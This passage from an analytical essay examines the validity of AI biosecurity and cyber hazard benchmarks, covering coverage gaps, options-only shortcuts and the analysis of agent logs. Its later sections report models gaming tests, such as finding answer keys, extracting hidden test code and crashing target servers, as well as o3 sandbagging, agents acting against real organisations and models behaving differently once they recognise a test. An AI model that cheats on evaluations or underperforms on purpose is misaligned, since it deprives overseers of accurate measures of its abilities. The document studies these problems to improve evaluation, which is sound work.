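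At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether each question was too sensitive to publish. Removing those questions makes the benchmark safer but lowers its content validity, since questions too dangerous to publish are usually highly relevant.

Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions from WMDP as too sensitive, and used them as a private test of how much the omission mattered. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after the researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge from the models. This is some reason to treat a WMDP score as a guide to a model's knowledge of more sensitive facts. But the test covered only two models, and both sets of questions came from the same project.

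WMDP covers some steps much better than others. Li and colleagues aimed to cover every stage of developing and using a biological weapon, from the initial idea through design, building and testing to release. But their account of the biology questions names no design topics, and it covers release mainly through the history of biological weapons, because they held back more sensitive material. In cyber security, they concentrated on finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them, which is often the hardest stage. Their breakdown adds up to 2,225 cyber questions, somewhat more than the final set, with 1,455 in this stage and 21 in reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target.

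Ho and Berg suggest that WMDP resembles a science quiz because its designers wanted to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models, not to measure practical laboratory knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that memorised facts may be over-represented, because many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that models have probably seen in training. Models can also answer some questions from the answer options alone. Ho and Berg base their criticism on their own reading of the questions, which a panel of raters could check.

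### Tests that come closer to laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test covers a smaller area more realistically, with questions supplied by dozens of virologists. Ho and Berg consider it much more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's collection of biology research tasks, because its questions are difficult and focus on practical knowledge of virology. In a coverage table, though, nearly all the questions would fall under finding faults. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai also points out that the test only measures single-turn conversations, so the model never has to ask for more information.

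ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench, also tests troubleshooting, but it asks models to find errors that its designers added to published protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble real ones, and they note that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

Their doubt about realism seems the more serious objection. Someone who follows a correct protocol can still fail because of a contaminated sample or a badly calibrated machine, faults that no reader could find in the text. The availability of the correct protocol matters less when someone has adapted a procedure, because there may be no published version to compare it with. BioLP-bench, a similar test, partly addresses the problem that a model could find a mistake by comparing the text with the original. According to a developer's description in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, each of its protocols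 contains one fatal mistake and several harmless changes. A model that only spots the differences therefore cannot tell which one matters.

Liu and colleagues chose the three jobs in ABC-Bench to match steps on one possible path to a hazardous DNA sequence. They recommend that a benchmark's jobs together cover such a path, so that evaluators can estimate how likely a model is to complete all of it. They acknowledge that their own three do not cover every step. They consider the most important limitation to be that an agent can do most of the work by writing code, so the benchmark relies heavily on one skill even though it covers several steps.

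The researchers also tried one of the jobs in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts that made a robot join standard pieces of DNA from a commercial kit, while a person loaded the scripts and passed back any error messages. All three attempts worked. This result is good evidence that the robot job resembles real robot work, but the researchers had already obtained, set up and stocked the robot, and a novice might find those steps harder than writing the script.

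### Deriving questions from the steps of an attack

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) derived their questions from the steps of an attack. They covered only bacterial weapons. With ten biosecurity experts, they divided the attack process into 9 categories and 27 elements. The experts then identified 117 tasks and marked each as essential or only helpful.

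Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. The researchers included non-experts because unskilled attackers would ask more basic questions, and because they think such people are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model. They then merged duplicates and removed questions that people could easily answer without AI or that concerned terrorism in general, which left 1,361. Of these, 547 concern acquisition and production, and 95 concern operational security, which most biology benchmarks omit.

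Grouping the questions by task can reveal a danger that the average score doesn't show. Ackerman and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that fails 75% of the questions but whose correct answers together give fairly complete instructions for one task. Suppose a test has 20 tasks with five questions each. A model that answers 25 questions correctly might get every question right on five tasks, or only one or two right on each of the 20. Both results score 25%, but the first is probably more useful to an attacker.

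The framework depends on expert judgement throughout. Ackerman and colleagues admit that, as far as they know, nobody who develops these benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack, so a real attacker might find a route that the experts missed. Removing easily answered questions makes sense for measuring what AI adds, but the number of questions left for each task no longer shows how much knowledge the task requires. Outsiders also cannot fully check the coverage, because the researchers share the ordered list of tasks only with vetted users. In the second paper of the series, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) describe how they produced the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark dataset.

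### What written questions leave out

Hands-on skill is the most obvious omission. Whether it counts as construct underrepresentation depends on what the benchmark is claimed to show. A test of a language model's advice does not need to include handling samples, because the model cannot handle them itself. But if the claim is that the model can help a novice succeed, the test should include guiding someone who is clumsy and describes problems badly. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) likewise puts more weight on what a person can do at the bench than on a computational benchmark. Multiple-choice questions are particularly unlike practical work because, as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) points out, real attackers face open-ended problems without a list of options.

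Written tests are also weak evidence of whether someone could get the materials and equipment. Li and colleagues think knowledge is worth testing even if materials are the main obstacle. They say automation and outsourcing may make equipment easier to get, and note that some knowledge helps people get around controls on materials. They also argue that knowledge of more dangerous agents increases the potential damage even if other obstacles remain. These are good reasons to include knowledge in a benchmark, but they do not justify treating a knowledge test as a measure of the whole process.

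Persistence is harder to test. A benchmark question ends when the model answers it, but someone developing a weapon might fail for months and decide after each failure whether to repeat the experiment, change it or give up. Ho and Berg worry that even laboratory trials may be too short to capture this, and that attackers may be more motivated than volunteers. A written test could cover a small part of this by giving the model a series of failed results and checking whether its advice improves.

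These gaps are all worse in chemistry. The 408 chemistry questions make up only 11% of WMDP, and they cover explosives as well as chemical weapons. In a nearly identical set of 412, Li and colleagues classify 130 questions as general knowledge, 20 as purification and 21 as analysis. A single question therefore changes the score for purification or analysis by about five percentage points.

The Virology Capabilities Test, ProtocolQA and ABC-Bench are all biology tests, so they cannot fill the gap in chemistry coverage. The "Chemical & Biological" evaluation in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* covers two capability domains, both in biology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses WMDP's chemistry questions to assess chemical weapons risk, with the caveat that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability.

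### Whether partial coverage can still rule out a danger

Evaluators can reply that a test does not have to cover everything to rule a model out. If an attack requires certain knowledge and the model lacks it, the model's ability at the other steps does not matter. Similarly, a driving examiner can fail someone who cannot read a number plate without testing their parking. Li and colleagues trust low WMDP scores for a similar reason.

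The argument works only if the tested knowledge is necessary, and WMDP's design makes that difficult to show. A model could do badly on neighbouring topics and still know the few facts an attacker needs. There may also be several routes to the same weapon. Ackerman and colleagues' experts marked some tasks as helpful but not necessary, and others as applying only to certain routes.

Even knowledge that every attacker needs can come from somewhere other than the model. Suppose a project has two steps and the benchmark tests only the first. A user has a 50% chance of managing the first step and a 20% chance of managing the second, so the chance of completing both is 10%. A model that knows nothing about the first step scores zero on the benchmark, but if it raises the user's chance at the second step to 60%, the chance of completing both rises to 30%. For a user with only a 1% chance at the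 first step, the same help would raise the overall chance from 0.2% to 0.6%. A low score is therefore reassuring about people who would be very unlikely to manage the tested step without the model, but it is weak evidence about the risk from a trained virologist who needs help with something else.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, question whether tacit knowledge is as necessary as many safety assessments assume. They warn that relying on it as a barrier can create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His success makes it risky to assume without evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge will stop amateurs, though it does not show that an amateur could do virology, which requires different skills. Ho and Berg also think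 some sceptics overstate the importance of hands-on skill, because virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles.

The reply therefore justifies a rule-out only for users who lack the tested knowledge and cannot get it elsewhere, and only on routes that require that knowledge. This is narrower than evaluators might want. Designers could extend the rule-out by finding the tasks that experts consider essential on every route and writing most of their questions about those tasks. They would still need evidence that the intended users cannot manage these tasks with a search engine or a textbook.

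## Finding questions that can be answered without the hazardous knowledge

A multiple-choice question can cover the right subject and still fail to test it if models can answer it correctly from the options alone. Such shortcut questions add construct-irrelevant variance to a benchmark, meaning differences in score that come from something other than the capability being measured. Evaluators can find many of them with a test that requires no experts or new questions.

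### The options-only test

The evaluator deletes the text of each question, shows the model only the four lettered answers and asks it to choose one. A model that guesses at random will be right 25% of the time. If the correct answer is C most often, a model could beat 25% by always choosing C, so the evaluator should shuffle the options or use the score from always choosing the most common letter as the baseline. The evaluator then gives the same model the complete questions. The difference between its two scores shows how much it gains from reading the questions.

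*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) applied this test to large language models. Earlier researchers had trained special models on incomplete questions, but this study prompted existing ones. It tried four open models on three general benchmarks, and the model clearly beat the baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, on a common-sense test called HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style.

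Length is often the most obvious cue. A question writer may need several qualifications to make the correct answer strictly true, and may spend less effort on the wrong ones. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Specific detail can also give an answer away. According to Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, the correct answer to a WMDP cyber question is often the longest or most specific option.

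Sometimes the correct answer is the odd one out. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a school science question whose correct answer was a car engine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only the options, and its written reasoning included the observation that the engine was the only one that did not belong in a kitchen.

A high options-only score could also mean that the model has memorised the test. To check this, Balepur and colleagues, in the 2024 study, replaced all four options with copies of the correct answer or left them blank, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models beat the baseline in only one case, and barely. The researchers also showed the options one at a time and asked whether each was correct. On the two benchmarks of science and general knowledge, the models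 scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they were probably comparing the options with one another.

### Shortcuts in WMDP's biology questions

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch to find out whether removing the relevant biology documents from the training data would leave a model without hazardous knowledge. They needed a test that the models could not pass without that knowledge, so they gave three larger models the answer options from WMDP's biology section without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its reported training data ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

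All three models were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8%. O'Brien and colleagues classed these as shortcut questions and named the other 868 WMDP-Bio Robust. Chance explains very few of the 405. Three blind guessers would all be right on about

1,273 × (1/4)³ ≈ 20

questions. Even three models with the scores above would all be right on only about 179 if their successes were unrelated. The larger overlap means that the three models tended to succeed on the same questions.

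The robust set still contains some shortcuts, because the rule removes a question only if all three models get it right. Subtracting the 405 removed questions from each model's total shows that the models answered 34%, 29% and 27% of the robust questions correctly without reading them.

O'Brien and colleagues also converted 1,076 of the questions to a format in which the prompt doesn't list the answer options. The evaluator gives the model only the question, calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusts for answer length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. The researchers left out 197 questions that make no sense without the list, such as those with an "all of the above" option. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model.

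| Questions | Number | Accuracy | After correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biology questions | 1,273 | 72.4% | 63.2% |
| Shortcut questions | 405 | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| Robust questions | 868 | 64.6% | 52.8% |
| Questions recast without options | 1,076 | 46.3% | 28.4% |

The last column uses a standard correction. Suppose the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Its accuracy p will be

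p = k + (1 − k) × 0.25

which rearranges to

k = (p − 0.25) / 0.75

This gives (0.724 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.632 for all the questions and (0.646 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.528 for the robust ones.

The correction overstates knowledge when a model can guess better than chance. A short program that always picks the longest option scores 46%, which the formula would convert to knowing 28% of the answers, although the program uses no biology. If a model guesses correctly at rate g, the formula becomes (p − g) / (1 − g). With g at 50%, close to what the larger models scored from the options alone, Llama's 72.4% would correspond to knowing about 45% of the answers. That figure may be too low, since some of the guesses may draw on biology.

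Llama's 72.4% is therefore useful mainly for comparing it with other models that took the same test. Its 64.6% on the robust questions is better evidence that it can recognise correct biology. But those questions may also be harder, so the difference between the two scores does not measure how much Llama gained from shortcuts.

The 46.3% is harder to interpret because it comes from a different set of questions. The researchers dropped only 197 questions, so the set still includes at least 208 of the 405 shortcut questions. Dropping questions can't explain the whole fall, though. Llama answered 922 of the original 1,273 correctly. Even if those 922 included all 197 dropped questions, it would still have answered 725 of the other 1,076 correctly, or 67%. Recasting the questions therefore lowered its accuracy by at least 21 percentage points.

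Some of those points probably came from comparing the options, and others may reflect knowledge that the new format does not detect. A model may have learned a fact and still assign a low probability to the question writer's exact wording.

The format also affects comparisons between models. Llama scored three points above another open model, Tulu-3 8B, on the robust questions but nearly four points below it on the recast ones. O'Brien and colleagues' model, trained on unfiltered data, scored nine points below Google's Gemma-3 4B on the robust questions, but both scored about 36% on the recast ones. A small difference in multiple-choice scores is therefore weak evidence that one model has more knowledge of hazardous biology than another.

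### When guessing uses real knowledge

One of the shortcut questions that O'Brien and colleagues print asks what a viral enzyme does. The correct option is the longest and most detailed of the four. It is also the only one that fits how this kind of virus copies itself, so a virology student could pick it without seeing the question. The options-only test can't show whether a model chose it for its length and detail or from knowledge of virology.

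Models can sometimes work out the missing question. In the 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues asked Llama 2 to write a question from the options and then answer it. They looked at 43 cases in which the model chose the correct option and one of the options answered the question it had written. In 42% of them, the model's question meant the same as the original.

In the 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three general benchmarks. Every model scored well above chance when given only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a set of school science questions. To see how, the researchers read 180 pieces of written reasoning by three of the models. Some relied on superficial cues, such as one number looking "messier" than the others. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. Their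 guesses at the question matched the original 83% of the time when they got the answer right, compared with 9% when they got it wrong.

This is useful evidence against treating every options-only success as a flaw, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers ran three checks on this and still treat the reasoning as "soft evidence". They also could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. None of the benchmarks was a hazard benchmark, so the mix of strategies could differ on WMDP.

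O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that knowledge also matters on WMDP's shortcut questions. Removing biology documents from the training data lowered accuracy on these questions from 73.3% to 56.8%, and stricter filtering lowered it to 49.1%. Filtering should have made little difference if models were answering from wording alone. Accuracy on the robust questions fell less, from 43.2% to about 34% at both levels of filtering. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests probably doesn't explain the lower scores. When the researchers gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both gained only about two points on the robust set.

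The most likely explanation is that many of the 405 questions are easy. A model that knows basic biology can reject their wrong options without seeing the question, and it will also do well when it sees the question. Removing these questions therefore makes the test harder as well as cleaner. All seven models that O'Brien and colleagues compared scored 24 to 32 points higher on the shortcut questions than on the robust ones, but we can't tell from those scores how much of the difference comes from cues and how much from easier biology.

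Whether fact-based elimination counts as a shortcut depends on the claim being made about the model. Rejecting three false statements is reasonable evidence that a model knows certain biology, but weaker evidence that it can help someone, because real users do not supply a list of options.

The choice of screening models also affects which questions are kept. If O'Brien and colleagues had used Llama 3.3 alone, they would have removed 696 questions instead of 405. A single screening model removes many sound questions by chance, since random guessing would get about 318 right. Under their rule, adding a fourth model could only reduce the number removed. Newer models may be better at inferring questions, so screening with them could remove more questions that test real knowledge.

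Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by keeping every question and publishing the tested model's options-only score next to its ordinary one, as Balepur and colleagues recommended in 2024. They can then read the model's reasoning on the questions it guessed from the options alone and repair those with an obvious cue. On the hardest general benchmark in the 2025 study, some models scored about the same with and without the question until they were allowed to reason before answering. A similar result on a hazard benchmark would be a good reason to distrust the ordinary score.

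### Repairing the questions

The most direct remedy is to rewrite the wrong options, which test designers call distractors. In the school science example, Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, so that the correct answer also belonged in a kitchen. Gemini then picked a glass bottle. This was only one question, and revising a hazard benchmark this way would be slow. An expert would have to make each distractor as long and specific as the correct answer while keeping it false, and someone would have to check that the new text is safe to publish. Scores on the revised test also couldn't be compared with older ones.

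*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) proposes a change that takes less work. A program replaces one option at random with "None of the above", which becomes the correct answer if the program removed the original one. A model that picks the most convincing option will be wrong when the original answer is gone. Across 18 open models and a group of general benchmarks, scores fell by about 12 points on average, and the ranking changed. Qwen2.5-7B went from two points behind the much larger Llama-3.1-70B to 12 points behind.

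The method does not work on questions that ask for the best of several acceptable answers, because removing the best one leaves another defensible answer. Elhady and colleagues left such questions unchanged, including about a fifth of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. WMDP also has such questions. A lower score also does not prove that the earlier score came from shortcuts, because noticing that no option is correct is a harder task.

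Another approach, recommended by Balepur and colleagues in 2024, is to write matched questions modeled on Winograd pairs, in which a small change of wording changes the correct answer. Two questions could share four options but have different correct answers. A model that ignores the question and picks the same option both times can get only one right, so it scores zero if the evaluator gives credit only for getting both right. The drawback is that experts have to write twice as many questions and find options that suit both questions in a pair.

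Ivanov and Volkov (2025), in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, instead paired unrelated questions and asked models to answer both at once. On WMDP's biology questions, GPT-4o mini lost 31.6% of its original accuracy and GPT-4o lost 8.5%. In a second version, the options were all 16 combinations of an answer to one question and an answer to the other. Mistral Large lost 1.2% in the first version and 11.3% in the second.

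Pairing makes shortcuts less effective but does not remove them. If a model can guess each answer correctly half the time, it will get both right 25% of the time, compared with 6.25% for blind guessing. The format also adds difficulty because models are unfamiliar with it. After training on paired chemistry questions, GPT-4o mini's loss on biology shrank to 23.7% and GPT-4o's to 5.3%.

Ivanov and Volkov also added city names as extra wrong options. Nobody who understood the questions would choose a city, but going from four options to ten still cut the models' accuracy by 9 to 13%. They wanted to make old benchmarks hard enough to separate strong models again, and both changes do that. In a hazard benchmark, though, the lower scores can also mislead, because adding city names to the options does not make a model any less dangerous.

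Free-text answers remove the options altogether. The model writes its own answer and a person or another model marks it. But the marking can introduce errors. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right 40% of the time would then score

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.44

and a model that is never right would score 10%. Experts can estimate both error rates by marking a sample themselves, and the evaluator can then correct the score much as for guessing: (0.44 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.40. The rates may differ between models, however, if the grader is more lenient towards fluent writing. Models may also refuse more often when they have to write out hazardous information than when they only pick a letter. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, one open model refused just 0.6% of WMDP's biology questions and 1.7% of its chemistry questions.

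### Chemistry, cyber security and recent reports

O'Brien and colleagues screened only biology questions, although the same test would be easy to run on the others. Researchers who study knowledge removal have instead selected their own smaller sets. Sondej and Yang kept 144 biology and 203 cyber questions that they considered high quality, roughly a tenth of each original set. *RepSelect* (2026) keeps 189 biology and 298 cyber questions. It also measures the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, instead of asking the model to choose among options. This avoids shortcuts that depend on comparing options, but the measure is an average per token (a word or part of a word), so a fall that looks small can be large over a whole answer. With a fall of 13% per token, a 50-token answer keeps only 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, of its original probability.

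Developers still report scores on the full question sets. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, four open models score between 78% and 86% on WMDP's biology questions and between 65% and 77% on its chemistry questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives chemistry scores from 58.6% to 78.2%, with all four options shown each time. The usual correction for guessing, which assumes a 25% chance of picking the right option, lowers the ends of that range to 45% and 71%. If models could guess the chemistry answers correctly half the time, as the larger models did in biology, the corrected scores would be 17% and 56%. Testing the same models on the answer options without the questions would show which correction is closer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends confirming that performance does not collapse once evaluators control for shortcuts.

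### How shortcuts change the conclusions

Shortcuts usually make a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a developer adds safeguards once a model scores 60%. If the model guesses blindly when it doesn't know the answer, with a 25% chance of being right, it needs to know about 47% of the answers to reach that score. If shortcuts let it guess correctly half the time, it needs to know only 20%. Shortcuts therefore make a high score weaker evidence of hazardous knowledge, but a score near 25% would still be reassuring about the knowledge tested, because the model did no better than chance even with the cues available.

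The effect on studies of knowledge removal is less predictable. When O'Brien and colleagues removed biology documents under their weaker filter, accuracy fell by 11.6 points on the full set and 9.3 points on the robust questions. But as a share of the score above 25%, the fall was larger on the robust questions, at 51% compared with 42% on the full set. A study that reports only one of these measures on one set could therefore make the removal look either more or less effective.

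The filtered models scored at about chance on the recast questions. Their score of about 40% on the full set, taken alone, might suggest that a good deal of hazardous knowledge had survived. The recast format is not decisive either, because the unfiltered model scored only 36% on it, so filtering could not have lowered the score much. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues altered the filtered models' internal activity to draw out hidden knowledge. This raised the models' multiple-choice scores considerably but not their scores on the recast questions. The researchers suspect that it improved the models' test-taking rather than uncovering any knowledge of biology.

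A removal method can also affect recall and recognition differently. Sondej and Yang tried a method that strongly prevented a model from producing the hazardous answer, but the model could still recognise that answer among four options. A multiple-choice test would have missed most of the method's effect. They consider recognition much less harmful than recall, though they took the result as a warning that the method might fail in other ways.

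The opposite error, a low score from a model that still has the hazardous knowledge, is more dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. It lowered scores on the robust multiple-choice questions slightly more than removing the documents did. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which taught the model no hazardous biology, quickly undid the effect, so the knowledge had still been in the model when its score was low.

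## Checking how the model produced its answers

A model can score high by picking the best-worded option, or score low because training has suppressed its knowledge without removing it. Evaluators can't detect either problem from the score alone, so they look for response-process evidence by examining what the model did between receiving a task and submitting its answer.

When a benchmark tests an AI agent, evaluators can read a log, also called a transcript, of the agent's instructions, its messages, any reasoning it wrote down, the commands it ran and their results. They can often tell from the log whether the agent succeeded by using the intended skill, or whether it failed because it lacked the ability. A multiple-choice test may give them only the chosen letter to examine.

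### Reading the logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass rate is not credible without log analysis. They read hundreds of public logs from prominent agent benchmarks and leaderboards, sorted the problems they found, and compared them with problems that safety-testing organisations had reported. Some problems had inflated scores and others had lowered them. The paper collects documented cases, so it does not estimate how common each problem is.

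Kirgis and colleagues doubt that designers can foresee every shortcut, though they accept that a perfectly built benchmark would not need log analysis. They also answer the objection that any success should count, however the agent achieved it. They argue that a benchmark has to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and that a success that depends on a quirk of the test may not carry over.

Marking a run as a failure because the agent broke the rules is only partly justified in a hazard benchmark, because real attackers don't follow rules either. An agent that looks up the published solution to a hacking exercise has shown little about its ability to attack targets that have no published solution. But an agent that breaks into the scoring system has shown some hacking skill. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes agents that acted against real organisations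 during a test. An evaluator who marks such a run as a failure should still report what the agent did.

Reading every log is rarely practical. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests reading a varied sample first, including suspiciously quick successes, runs that hit a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. An automated scanner, often another language model, can then label the rest. People should check some of its labels, including those for logs in which it found nothing.

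Scanners need this check because the behaviour they look for is often rare. Suppose an agent cheats in 10 of 1,000 runs, and a scanner catches 9 of those 10 but also flags 2% of the 990 honest runs. It will flag about 29 runs, and about 20 of those will be false alarms.

### Successes that bypass the intended skill

Memorised answers are hard to detect in a log, because a model that remembers an answer may write the same thing as one that worked it out. The usual check is to test the model on held-out questions, which it cannot have seen in training. Suppose a model scores 80% on a public test and 65% on new questions of equal difficulty. If it could have answered 65 of every 100 public questions without memorising them, it must have remembered the answers to 15 of the other 35, or 43%. This assumes the two sets are equally hard, which is difficult to establish for specialist questions.

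An agent with internet access can also find the answers during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did this on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model noticed that the questions looked like a benchmark, guessed which one it was, and found and used the answer key. The log showed this behavior, which new questions would not necessarily have exposed in advance.

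Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched past evaluation logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At least 0.3% of the Cybench logs contained a success that came from cheating. CAISI identified three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so one answer found online could raise a model's score by up to 2.5 percentage points. Blocking internet access prevents this kind of cheating but also removes a tool that a real attacker would have.

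Evaluators themselves sometimes leak the answers. The official code for *TAU-bench*, which tests customer-service agents, included an agent whose prompt contained actual benchmark examples. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) discovered this from the logs after evaluating the agent.

Agents can also get credit for a task without doing it. In CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a cyber benchmark, some agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. Hamin and Edelman found successes due to cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs from that benchmark. Better scoring rules can close a known loophole, but the next model may find another.

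AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its cyber analysis attempted to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These figures include unsuccessful attempts, so they do not measure how much cheating would raise a score. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and knows of no successful cheating in those results, but it cannot rule out cheating that its reviewers missed.

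### Failures that do not show inability

In October 2025, AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* described 6,390 attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with nine models each attempting every task ten times. One model, which AISI calls B4, refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts. It mostly entered its refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

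How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on how they were spread across tasks, because AISI counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If B4 had refused 30% of attempts at random, its chance of refusing all ten attempts at a given task would have been 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If it had always refused the same 30% of tasks, it could not have scored above 70%, however skilled it was. The refusals seem to have been somewhat clustered, because the logs show that B4 hardly used its programming tools on seven of ten tasks that no model solved.

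Other models started work and then gave up, for example by asking the user for help or declaring the task impossible. Searches for apologetic phrases can miss these softer refusals. Dubois and colleagues instead had a language model sort complete transcripts into four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. This method can show that a model stopped trying, but not whether it would have succeeded.

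A better check is to repeat the test on a version of the model without refusal training. The developer usually has to supply one, and the changes that remove refusals may also affect the model's abilities. If the altered model does much better, the original score understated the model's abilities. If it does no better, weak tools or too little time may still be limiting its score.

An agent's computing budget can matter as much as refusals. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, the time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The 2025 study used the lower limit, so some of its agents may have failed because they were stopped too early. A larger budget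 does not always help, though. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

Evaluators can raise the budget, improve the tools and prompts, and repeat the attempts until the results stop improving. Repetition matters when success is rare. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Even a score that has levelled off is only the best result for the methods tried, and a determined user might find better ones.

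Flawed tasks also lower scores. In the airline section of TAU-bench, Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Some answer keys contradicted the policy the agent had to follow, and some customer records contained mistakes. Leaving out the flawed tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five tries from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The errors were real, but this method of finding them could only raise scores. The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and their automated reviewers looked for benchmark errors only in failed runs. The reviewers would have missed any flaw that let agents pass undeservedly. They also made mistakes. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, of which the researchers judged 12 to be sound. Before blaming a model for a failure, evaluators should confirm that someone can solve the task with the tools provided and that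 the scorer accepts the solution.

Finally, a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and so should answer incorrectly. Evaluators can compare scores on the same questions with and without a stated penalty for doing well. Lower scores with the penalty would be strong evidence of sandbagging, but equal scores would not rule it out, because the model might hold back in both conditions.

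### How cheating changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, encountered the scoring problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses such tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time.

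GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
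|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

Each rule for scoring cheating assumes something about how the model would have done without it. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed all four tasks by honest means, and counting it as success assumes that it would have solved them all. Dropping the runs assumes that it would have done about as well on those tasks as on the other six.

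That last assumption is doubtful if models cheat more on tasks that are difficult for them. Dropping the runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. This seems reasonable, but rests mainly on evidence from outside the test. METR's usual rule also guards against overstating a model's ability, whereas an evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous capability needs to avoid understating it. For that purpose, a run with cheating should count as unresolved until the model has attempted a repaired version of the task.

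### When a model recognises the test

Even a model that follows the rules may behave differently because it recognises a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the size of this change the Evaluation Differential:

ED = P_T − P_D

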